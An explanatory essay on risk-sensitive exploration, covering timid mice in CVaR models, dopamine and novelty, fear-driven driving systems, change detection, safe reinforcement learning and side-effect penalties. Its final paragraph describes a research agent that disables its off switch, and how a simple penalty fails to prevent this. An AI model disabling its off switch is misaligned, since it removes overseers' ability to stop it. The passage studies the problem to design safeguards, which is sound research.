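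The agent learns the risk of each step from experience, as if keeping a tally of $a$ detections and $b$ safe passes. Its risk estimate is $\mu = a/(a+b)$, and each safe visit adds 1 to $b$ for every risky step it included. A larger starting tally makes the belief harder to change. A mouse that starts with 1 detection in 4 and a mouse that starts with 25 in 100 both put the risk at 25%, but after ten safe visits the first mouse's estimate is 7% and the second's is still 23%. In the fitted models, brave and timid mice began with similar estimates for the second step, 22% and 28% on average, but the brave mice's beliefs were more flexible.

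The exploration reward comes from a pool $G$ that shrinks as the agent uses it:

$$r = \omega G_t, \qquad G_{t+1} = \min\{(1-\omega)G_t + f,\; G_0\}$$

Confident visits take a larger fraction $\omega$ of the pool, so they yield more and drain it faster. From a full pool of $G_0 = 11$, one confident step yields 1.1 and one cautious step 0.98. If the pool never refilled, the eleventh confident step would yield only 0.38. But the pool refills by $f$ at every step, as if the object might have changed or the mouse had forgotten some of what it learned, so the mouse eventually has a reason to come back.

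Finally, the agent maximizes CVaR over what could happen next. If $b$ stands for its current beliefs and $\bar T$ for the probabilities they imply, the value of a state is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\Big[r(s) + \gamma \min_{\xi}\sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,\bar T(s,a,s')\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

The weights $\xi$ shift probability towards bad outcomes, but they can multiply a probability by at most $1/\alpha$, and the adjusted probabilities must still add up to 1. Shen and Dayan apply this adjustment at every step (*nested* CVaR), so caution compounds. Suppose the agent believes it has a 1/4 chance of being detected and, if detected, a 1/4 chance of dying. Under these beliefs, its chance of death is 1/16. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it doubles both probabilities and acts as if the chance were 1/4. Applying CVaR once to the total return would avoid this compounding, but it can lead an agent to abandon its plan halfway.

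### How caution confirms itself

In the model, every mouse begins cautiously because the imagined danger outweighs the reward of a confident visit. Brave mice have flexible beliefs, expect little extra danger from longer visits and have a relatively high $\alpha$, so a few safe visits are enough to make confident ones worthwhile for them. These mice then stay longer each time, which saves trips, and come less often once the pool runs low. Intermediate mice also become confident, but their pool is large or refills quickly, so they keep up their visits.

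Timid mice have steeper and less flexible hazard beliefs and a lower $\alpha$. They learn little about longer visits from their short ones. If a mouse puts the risk of the second step at 25% and the extra risk of the third at 30%, it estimates the risk of a three-step visit at 47.5%. Enough safe two-step visits can bring the 25% estimate close to zero, but they leave the 30% estimate unchanged. The estimated risk of a three-step visit therefore stays at 30% or more until the mouse tries one.

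Meanwhile the exploration pool drains. If it runs low before the mouse's beliefs have changed enough, the mouse waits at the nest for it to refill, then makes another short, cautious visit and goes back. Shen and Dayan call this *self-censoring*. Each decision is right given the mouse's beliefs, but together they keep it from collecting the evidence that would reassure it. The doctor who gave up on drug B after three failures was in the same position.

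The model implies that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, since nothing bad ever happens to them, though this could take a very long time. The experiment ended too soon to check. Shen and Dayan expect that forcing a mouse to stay near the object would speed up the change. That would help only if the object is harmless, which the mouse cannot know beforehand.

### Pessimism or risk aversion

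Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse was pessimistic or risk-averse. For each mouse, many combinations of risk aversion and hazard beliefs fitted the behaviour about equally well, from strong risk aversion with mild beliefs to weak risk aversion with pessimistic ones. A model in which every mouse had $\alpha = 1$ and only the beliefs varied fitted just as well.

Varying only $\alpha$ could not explain the data. Some mice progressed from two-step visits to three-step visits but never to four, which suggests that they saw a particular danger in the fourth step. Lowering $\alpha$ does not affect that step alone. It delays the switch to confident visits or, if $\alpha$ is low enough, prevents it. So the data require different beliefs, but they don't show whether the mice also differed in risk aversion.

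This is partly because the model had little data to match. It has nine adjustable numbers for each mouse, and Shen and Dayan fitted them to four or five summary statistics, such as the time of the switch to confident visits. With so much freedom, a close fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. The model also cannot reproduce the behavior of a few mice whose visits got shorter over time.

A second group of nine mice already knew the object from their home cages when they met it in the arena. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. In the fits, this group had milder hazard beliefs than the brave mice that met a new object, as one would expect, along with a smaller exploration pool and a higher $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ measures a lasting temperament, knowing the object should not change it. But the difference in $\alpha$ may not be real, because a change in either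 $\alpha$ or the hazard beliefs can explain the same behavior.

The two explanations make different predictions once the agent knows the odds. In the example with the 5% chance of losing 10 points, the pessimist will start approaching once enough experience has corrected its estimate. The agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ will still refuse, because it correctly values those odds at −4.5. Safe experience can therefore correct pessimism but not risk aversion, so a designer who wants a timid robot to explore more needs to know which of the two it has. Shen and Dayan raise the same question about treating anxiety disorders and call for tasks that better distinguish the two.

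### A threat that grows before it fades

Akiti and colleagues had explained the same mice's behaviour without planning or an imagined predator. In their model, a new object starts with a level of predicted threat, which the mouse corrects through experience. They call this starting level a *shaping bonus*, a reinforcement learning term for a provisional value that guides early behaviour without changing what the agent finally learns.

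The prediction spreads from the object to the places the mouse passes on its way there. For simplicity, suppose there are only two places, one near the object and one at it. Each visit moves the threat predicted near the object a fifth of the way towards the threat predicted at the object. It also moves the threat predicted at the object a fifth of the way towards zero, since nothing happens there. The mouse keeps away once the threat predicted near the object exceeds 3.

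| Visits | At the object, starting at 10 | Nearby | At the object, starting at 5 | Nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The mouse whose prediction starts at 5 never crosses the threshold, so it gets used to the object. The mouse whose prediction starts at 10 crosses it after two visits and stops coming, so its prediction stays at 3.2. If it had made ten visits, its prediction would have fallen below 3. Akiti and colleagues add the mouse's uncertainty about the threat to the model, which explains why even the boldest mice kept their tails behind them at first.

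In both accounts, avoidance can trap a timid mouse by preventing it from learning, but the accounts differ on how the mouse gets there. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse's sense of danger grows over the first visits. In Shen and Dayan's model, it shrinks from the start, and the mouse withdraws because the reward for exploring shrinks faster. Shen and Dayan's model also explains why timid mice kept returning occasionally, which a mouse stuck above a fixed threshold would not do, but Akiti and colleagues' model has more direct evidence from the brain.

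### Dopamine and novelty

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. According to the standard theory, a burst of dopamine signals a *reward prediction error*, meaning that events turned out better than expected, and makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did. If novelty is itself a reward, new things should set off such bursts.

One study supports this idea. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that people's choices in a reward-learning task best fit a model that gives unfamiliar options a higher starting value than familiar ones. This bonus was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine and responds to reward. But the task was about gaining rewards, so people had little reason to treat an unfamiliar option as a threat.

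Recordings from mice suggest the opposite. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, measured the activity of dopamine fibres while mice smelled new odours. In the ventral striatum, the fibres did not respond to a new odour, even the first time. They took two weeks of training to begin responding to an odour that predicted water. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, the response to new odours was strong from the beginning and faded over 30 presentations. It faded less when the odour came before an unpleasant puff of air.

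The dopamine response in the tail of the striatum seems to reinforce avoidance. According to *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, mice without these neurons avoided new or intense stimuli less, although their initial avoidance was normal. Mice also avoided an option if choosing it activated these neurons' fibres with light. Akiti and colleagues found that mice without these neurons spent more time near a new object and exposed their tails more often. In 15 mice with the neurons intact, those with larger dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. Once the researchers accounted for the number of earlier visits, the size of the response during a visit did not explain whether that visit was cautious. This fits better with a signal that changes later behaviour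 than with one that directly triggers a retreat.

But the tail responds to more than threats. Menegas and colleagues also recorded responses there to water and to a quiet tone. Akiti and colleagues think the tail reacts to how physically striking a stimulus is, and that the brain uses this as a first guess at danger. They think this makes sense because waiting to learn from injury or death would be too harmful.

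Later work confirms the link with avoidance. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) confronted reward-seeking mice with a moving object. They found that dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance even when the mice lost rewards as a result. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes a follow-up in which this dopamine response declined over repeated encounters, which helped the mice turn from defence to seeking rewards.

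The two regions' roles are less clearly divided than this suggests. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports that new stimuli increase dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, found that removing the dopamine neurons that serve the ventral striatum made mice worse at both avoiding a threat and pursuing water. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* proposes that the response to novelty helps the brain represent how uncertain it is, which would make the response neither a reward nor a warning. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a single novelty reward that dopamine delivers throughout the striatum, but novelty could still be rewarding in some tasks,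 especially where nothing bad can happen.

### Fear signals in machines

In 2016 Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed giving artificial agents an *intrinsic fear*, in which a second neural network learns to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The learning algorithm subtracts a multiple of that probability from the value of the next state. Lipton's group wanted to keep agents from forgetting dangers they had learned to avoid. But the second network needed examples of catastrophes, so the agent had to go through some first.

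A driving system from 2026 combines fear with curiosity. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call it SAGE. It uses several neural networks that predict what will happen next. Its fear signal combines the predicted probability $\hat c$ of a safety violation, such as a collision, with the networks' uncertainty $\hat\sigma$:

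$$F = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

When $F$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, an expert takes over the controls. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. Curiosity $C$ is the networks' prediction error, and it sets the threshold:

$$\tau = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

where $\rho$ rescales the error to lie between 0 and 1 by comparing it with recent errors. Suppose fear is 0.4 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road, with $\rho = 0$, the threshold is 0.6 and the car drives on. If the last few moments went very differently from what it predicted and $\rho = 0.75$, the threshold drops to 0.3 and the expert takes over. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would have headed towards the same situation.

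Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 scenarios built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, and on harder versions in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously. The table gives the share of scenarios that ended in a collision. FNI-RL is a driving method from 2023 that also learns a fear signal.

| Method | Recorded traffic | More dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
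| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

They also drove a small ground robot through four indoor obstacle courses, 20 times each. The robot reached the goal in all 80 trials with SAGE and in 47 with SAC. With HG-DAgger, which learns from an expert's corrections without a fear signal, it reached the goal in 70. Much of SAGE's advantage over SAC may therefore come from having an expert to learn from. The comparisons do not include a version of SAGE without the curiosity term, so they do not show how much lowering the threshold after a surprise helps.

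The design also has a weakness, because the car can measure its prediction error only after something unexpected has happened. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, the threshold drops one step late, and any earlier warning has to come from the fear signal. The car also faces a version of the noisy-TV problem. A sensor that flickers in heavy rain produces large prediction errors without any danger, so the car could keep calling for help. Comparing each error with recent ones should limit this when the noise is steady. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that damaged or degraded sensors can cause late or needless interventions.

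SAGE avoids the timid mouse's problem. A mouse that retreats from an object learns nothing more about it, but when the expert takes over, the vehicle continues through the situation and the agent learns from what happens. In one of the indoor courses, a moving obstacle repeatedly cut across the robot's path. The expert usually stopped abruptly, but over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the robot found a way to pass behind the obstacle without stopping. Learning this way depends on an expert who can already handle what is new to the agent. When Hu and colleagues moved a simulated car to an unfamiliar route, for example, the expert was a policy they had already trained on that route.

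## Sudden change in a familiar world

The mice were wary of an object they had never seen, but an agent can also have trouble with a familiar one. Suppose a robot recharges by pressing a lever, which has worked on 90% of several thousand presses. Today the lever fails twice in a row. It looks the same, so counting how often the robot has seen it gives no warning. The robot has to judge from the failures alone whether it has been unlucky or the lever has broken.

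### Bad luck, ignorance and change

*Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Expected uncertainty*, which economists call risk, is the randomness that remains even when the agent knows the odds. A lever that works 90% of the time still fails about once in ten presses. *Estimation uncertainty* is ignorance of the odds, which more data would reduce. A robot that has pressed a lever only twice is still very unsure how often it works. *Unexpected uncertainty* is the possibility that the odds have suddenly changed.

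Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, give the example of a bakery. Its croissants taste slightly different every day, and a customer who has eaten only one can't tell how good they usually are. If the bakery hires a new pastry chef, even a regular customer's experience may no longer apply. A bad croissant should hardly change the regular's opinion if it is just day-to-day variation, but should change it a lot if there is a new chef.

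### Three failures in a row

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the lever broke overnight and now works only half the time. After $k$ failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a change as

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5^k}{0.02 \times 0.5^k + 0.98 \times 0.1^k}$$

The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows apply the same reasoning to a lever that used to work 60% of the time and to one that the robot has pressed just twice, successfully both times. Before pressing the last lever, the robot treated every success rate as equally likely.

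| Lever before the possible change | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works 90% of the time, well known | 2% | 9% | 34% | 72% |
| Works 60% of the time, well known | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 4% |
| Two presses, both successful | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A failure is strong evidence of change only if the agent had good reason to expect success. With the reliable lever, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five, and it takes almost three successes to cancel one failure.

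An agent that raises the alarm too easily will often be wrong. If the robot declares a change after two failures in a row, a lever that still works 90% of the time will cause a false alarm about every 110 presses. Waiting for three failures reduces this to about one every 1,110 presses, but the robot then takes 14 presses on average to notice a real drop to 50%, up from six. More refined tests have the same trade-off, including CUSUM, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the classical methods. CUSUM keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never below zero, and it raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

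No test can detect a change that leaves no trace in the data. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened joint that its present task doesn't use. Its observations are the same as they would be if the joint were sound, so watching for longer doesn't help. The robot has to move the joint on purpose to find the weakness, preferably before a task depends on it. In this case, an agent that never explores is less safe, because it finds out about the damage only when it needs the joint.

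### Learning faster or retreating

An agent that suspects a change can learn faster, so that new results quickly replace old ones. In many models, the agent moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. This fraction is the *learning rate*. Bruckner and colleagues describe a model in which the rate $\alpha$ varies:

$$\alpha = \omega + \tau - \omega\tau$$

Here $\omega$ is the probability of a change, and $\tau$ is the share of the agent's total uncertainty that comes from not knowing the odds. Suppose the well-known lever fails three times in a row, with $\tau$ staying at 0.05 and $\omega$ rising from 9% to 34% to 72%. The learning rate then rises from 0.14 to 0.37 to 0.73, and the estimated success rate falls from 90% to 78%, 49% and 13%. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, the estimate would still be 77% after the third failure.

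Neither estimate is right. If the lever has changed, it works 50% of the time, so the fast learner has overreacted to three results and the slow learner has barely reacted. An agent that knew the only two possibilities were 90% and 50% would estimate 61%. Fast learning lets an agent drop outdated beliefs sooner, but for a while its estimates depend on very few observations.

The other response is to retreat to a trusted policy, for example by stopping, returning to base or handing control to an expert. Whether this is better depends partly on how much a wrong choice loses. Suppose that carrying on gains the robot 1 point if nothing has changed and loses it $L$ points if something has, while retreating gains nothing. Before the reliable lever has failed at all, retreating is better on average if $L$ is above 49. That threshold falls to about 10 after one failure and to 0.4 after three.

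The trusted policy must also still work after the change. A robot that suspects its wheels have lost their grip may be no safer driving back to base than driving on. An agent that stays in its refuge may also never learn what has changed, like the timid mouse that made only short visits. It therefore needs a low-risk way to test the world, such as trying its brakes at walking pace.

Nguyen and Huynh propose a rule for when to stop relying on the fallback. After a limited number of test movements, the agent predicts how well an adjusted policy would do at a task. It uses the policy only if a cautious lower bound on its return reaches a set minimum:

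$$\text{lower bound} = \hat\mu - \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

In this formula $\hat\mu$ is the predicted return, $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of falling short. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is three standard deviations below the prediction. If the agent predicts 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, the bound is 50. If the required minimum is 60, the agent uses the fallback. If further tests halve the standard deviation, the bound rises to 65 and the agent can use the adjusted policy. The bound's reliability depends on the agent's model of what might have changed, which here assumes that at most one part has failed.

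### How people respond to possible change

*Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012) examined how 62 people chose among six options whose odds changed without notice. Three blue options paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and three red ones paid 2, 0 or −2. On each turn, the odds of all the blue options had a 1 in 16 chance of changing together, and those of the red options had a 1 in 4 chance. The participants knew that the odds would change and that red was less stable, but not how often either colour changed.

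The researchers compared several models of the roughly 500 choices each person made. The most successful one starts with an option's expected value $Q$, subtracts the person's estimation uncertainty $u$ about it, and adds the probability $c$ that its colour has just changed:

$$\text{score} = Q - u + c$$

For the option the person has just tried, the model also subtracts $c$. Suppose two red options both have an expected value of 0.5 and an estimation uncertainty of 0.3, and a surprising result from one of them suggests a 72% chance that red has changed. The other option then scores 0.92, and the one just tried scores −0.52.

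A model with only the term for change fitted 95% of the participants better than one with only the penalty for ignorance. A model with both did better still for 82%. So people were drawn to options that might have changed and avoided options they knew poorly. The researchers call the first tendency "novelty seeking", although it concerns the chance that an option has changed, not how rarely someone has met it. The model penalizes the option just tried, so part of its good fit may simply come from people leaving an option after a surprising result.

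In 500 simulated games, agents that used both terms also earned the most, and agents that preferred poorly known options earned less than agents that avoided them. This advantage may not hold in stable settings, because the red odds changed every four turns on average, so whatever an agent learned about a red option was soon out of date.

People did much worse when nobody had warned them about changes. In their earlier study, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts gave some participants no information about how the game worked, and told others everything except that the odds could jump. Most in both groups never noticed the jumps, even though the second group's instructions said the description was incomplete. One participant said of a run of losses on a favourite option, "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one". An agent that follows Bayes' rule will also miss a change if it rules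 out change from the start. If the 2% in the lever example were 0%, the probability of a change would remain zero after any number of failures.

The brain may track the two kinds of surprise separately. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* summarizes a theory by Yu and Dayan in which the chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. *How uncertain are you?* offers indirect support. It found that people's pupils, whose size is linked to noradrenaline activity, stayed wider after feedback when unexpected uncertainty was high. *Exploring replay* cites an experiment in which mice preferred to explore a familiar object that had moved to a new place, but did so less when drugs impaired the release of noradrenaline and dopamine.

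### One open door, six objectives

The objectives from earlier sections treat such changes differently. Suppose a robot has passed a door 98 times and always found it shut. Today the door is open. The robot's model started with one imaginary sighting of each state, so it had given "open" a probability of 1%.

For the first four objectives in the table, the numbers are the rewards for seeing the door shut or open. For the last two, they depend on what happens if the robot goes through. Drive reduction applies the earlier battery formula to a robot that starts with 20% charge, uses one percentage point to look inside, and may find a charger that adds ten. For CVaR, going through has the same odds as approaching the unfamiliar object in the earlier example, a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of losing 10. The units differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

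| Objective | Door shut, or robot stays out | Door open, or robot goes in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 0.10 | 1.00 | attracts |
| Prediction error (squared) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | attracts |
| Learning progress | 0.0001 | 0.68 | attracts while predictions improve |
| Surprise minimization | −0.01 | −4.61 | repels |
| Drive reduction | 0 | +1,359 with a charger, −161 without | depends on need and expectations |
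| CVaR, worst 10% of cases | 0 | −4.5 | repels |
| CVaR, all cases (the average) | 0 | +0.45 | attracts |

The event is the same in every row, but the sign depends on the objective and, with drive reduction, also on the robot's state. A robot at 20% charge gains on average by going in if the chance of finding a charger is above about 11%. A fully charged robot can gain nothing from a charger, so it stays out.

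These preferences change if the door stays open. The first three rewards fade. The surprise-minimizing robot rates the two states equally after 98 passes with the door open, then prefers it open. It could also avoid the wait by shutting the door itself.

The first four rewards don't depend on why the door is open. Drive reduction and CVaR can score a delivery and a burglary differently, but only if the robot already has some estimate of what each could lead to.

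### Why safety guarantees lapse

A change can also invalidate limits that an agent has learned correctly. Suppose a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs about half a metre to stop on a dry floor. From this it learns a *safe set*, the states it can be confident are safe. The set includes every position more than 0.6 metres from a ledge. If someone then mops the floor and halves the friction, the stopping distance doubles to about a metre, and a robot that keeps to its old limit can go over the edge.

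*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a car with a fixed limit of 40 miles per hour. That speed can be dangerous on a motorway, where other traffic is faster, and off-road, where the car should go much slower. The survey found that most methods for changing environments assume gradual change, and that all but two of those reviewed offer only soft guarantees, such as a limit on the average number of violations. Hard guarantees require the designer to know the safe states in advance, but those states may change too. An agent can preserve a hard guarantee by staying in familiar territory, provided the change doesn't reach that territory.

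The danger is greatest just after the change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on simulated robots. Two of the robots lost and regained legs, and a third, a robot arm, switched between household tasks that it had to do without tipping over a coffee mug. Safety violations rose at the start of a new task, even though the safety limits stayed the same throughout. With CPO, a widely used safe learning method, they rose again when the arm returned to a task it had already practised. Safe EWC, the paper's own method, avoided these spikes but completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

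Some methods update the safety check as the world changes. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) estimate hidden properties such as friction from the robot's recent movements. A *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then predicts where each proposed action would lead and adds a margin for error. In the basic version, with 99 past prediction errors and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This works if the next error is likely to resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful just after a sudden change. Kwon and colleagues use a version that adjusts the margin over time, but it can respond to larger errors only after they occur.

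LILAC+, a method that Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tested in simulated driving, tries to act earlier. It forecasts how conditions will change and adjusts limits such as the required gap to the car in front. It also compares how fast the agent would have to adapt with how fast it can:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{adaptation speed required}}{\text{adaptation speed available}}$$

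If $\rho$ is above 1, the agent may not be able to keep up, so LILAC+ tightens the limits. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods generally lack an explicit test of this kind. LILAC+ also divides the agent's remaining allowance for safety costs over the steps left, and allows less per step when it predicts high risk. If an action would break the current limits, LILAC+ replaces it with a cautious fallback.

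The simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Fixed limits prevented 97% of the violations. LILAC+ prevented two-thirds of the remaining violations but earned 8% less reward. Its safety argument holds only if the forecasts are accurate, the limits are chosen correctly, and at least one safe action is available at every moment, which may not be true for a car whose brakes have just failed.

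The experiment also left out the hardest part of the lever problem, which is detecting that something has changed. LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and Coursey and colleagues likewise assumed that the agent knows when its task changes. On a real road, the car would have to detect the change from its own sensors, and it would drive under the old limits until it did.

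## Irreversible actions and the limits of trial and error

A car that notices a change late can still learn from its mistakes if it survives them. An action is *reversible* if the agent can return to the state it was in before. Reversibility is often a matter of degree, since returning may take a long time or work only some of the time. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects.

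Some irreversible actions do not lead into a trap. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to break eggs, which it cannot undo, to make an omelette. Whether a state is a trap also depends on the reward. A robot locked in a storeroom is in a trap if it earns points for deliveries, but not if it earns them for guarding the storeroom. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats a state as a trap only if the losses in it never end. An action that loses 1,000 points once and changes nothing afterwards does not lead into a trap in this sense, because the loss becomes negligible over a long enough future.

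Kosoy uses two imaginary worlds to show that trial and error alone cannot reliably avoid traps. In the first, action *a* earns 1 point per step forever, and action *b* traps the agent permanently in a state that earns nothing. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which world it is in and starts with *a* with probability $p$. It gets trapped with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so in at least one of them the risk is a half or more. A cleverer agent would do no better, because the two worlds look the same until it acts. To avoid traps reliably, an agent needs information that does not come from its own trials, such as a map or somebody to ask.

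### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel allow an agent to explore only where it can probably get back. The agent leaves a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At an unpredictable time $T$ somebody recalls it, perhaps because a helicopter is low on fuel, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy for which

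$$P\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T, \text{ then } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

This probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

Simpler rules, such as a list of forbidden states, are not enough because the risk also depends on how often the agent visits a state. If each crossing of an icy bridge has a 10% chance of stranding a robot, one crossing meets a requirement of at least an 80% chance of not being stranded, but five crossings reduce that chance to 59%. Requiring that a way back exist is also not enough, because the agent may be unable to identify it. A robot at the bottom of a shaft with one sound ladder and one rotten one may choose the rotten one if it cannot tell them apart.

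Planning with average probabilities is unsafe too. Suppose the door home is equally likely to be always open or always locked. An agent that averages the two possibilities assumes the door opens on half of all attempts, so it calculates a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts, when the real chance is 50% no matter how often it tries.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. This condition excludes every unsafe policy if the agent's beliefs are sound, but it also excludes some safe ones. On one test map, it overestimated a 20% risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

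In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
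|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the most cautious setting. A required level of 100% made exploration impossible. The required level applies to a single trip, so the total risk grows with each trip.

An exploring agent must be able to reach a place safely and also return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested these two requirements separately on similar terrain. A rover that avoided dangerous slopes but did not check for a way back soon had no safe route to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back treated every place as reachable, including those it could not safely drive to. A rover that met both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could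 safely reach.

The rule's effect also depends on how home is defined. If home means only the robot's position, the robot can knock over a vase and still return home. If home also includes the state of the vase, the rule forbids breaking it, because the robot could never restore it. That stricter rule would also forbid useful irreversible actions, such as cracking eggs to make an omelette.

### Penalties for lost options

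Krakovna and colleagues replace the ban with a penalty, which a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh. The agent receives $r - \beta d$, where $d$ measures how many options it has lost compared with a *baseline* state $s'$, such as the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

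Here $s$ is the current state, $|S|$ is the number of possible states, and $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it cannot get there at all. In another version, $R$ is smaller for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore the robot's position. There are eight possible states, and a robot that has broken nothing can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so $d = 4/8 = 0.5$. After it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven of the eight states, so $d = 7/8 = 0.875$. A cruder penalty, equal to 1 whenever the agent cannot restore the baseline, is the same in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. With $\beta = 10$, the relative reachability penalty for breaking one vase is 5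 points. The robot would therefore not break a vase to take a shortcut worth 1 point, but it would break an egg, at the same 5-point penalty, to make an omelette worth 50.

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. In one simulation, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems. But doing nothing in a car on a winding road leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would receive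 no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$r_{\text{AUP}} = r - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

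$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could still achieve on extra goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random, because breaking a machine, for example, interferes with so many goals that it probably interferes with the intended one too, even if nobody has specified that goal correctly. In one grid task, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

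The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue its goals for longer. But the simplest version failed to stop the agent from disabling the switch. Suppose an extra goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step leaves it worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch a step later. The penalty is the difference, which is 1 point before scaling, instead of 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing predicted outcomes several steps ahead.

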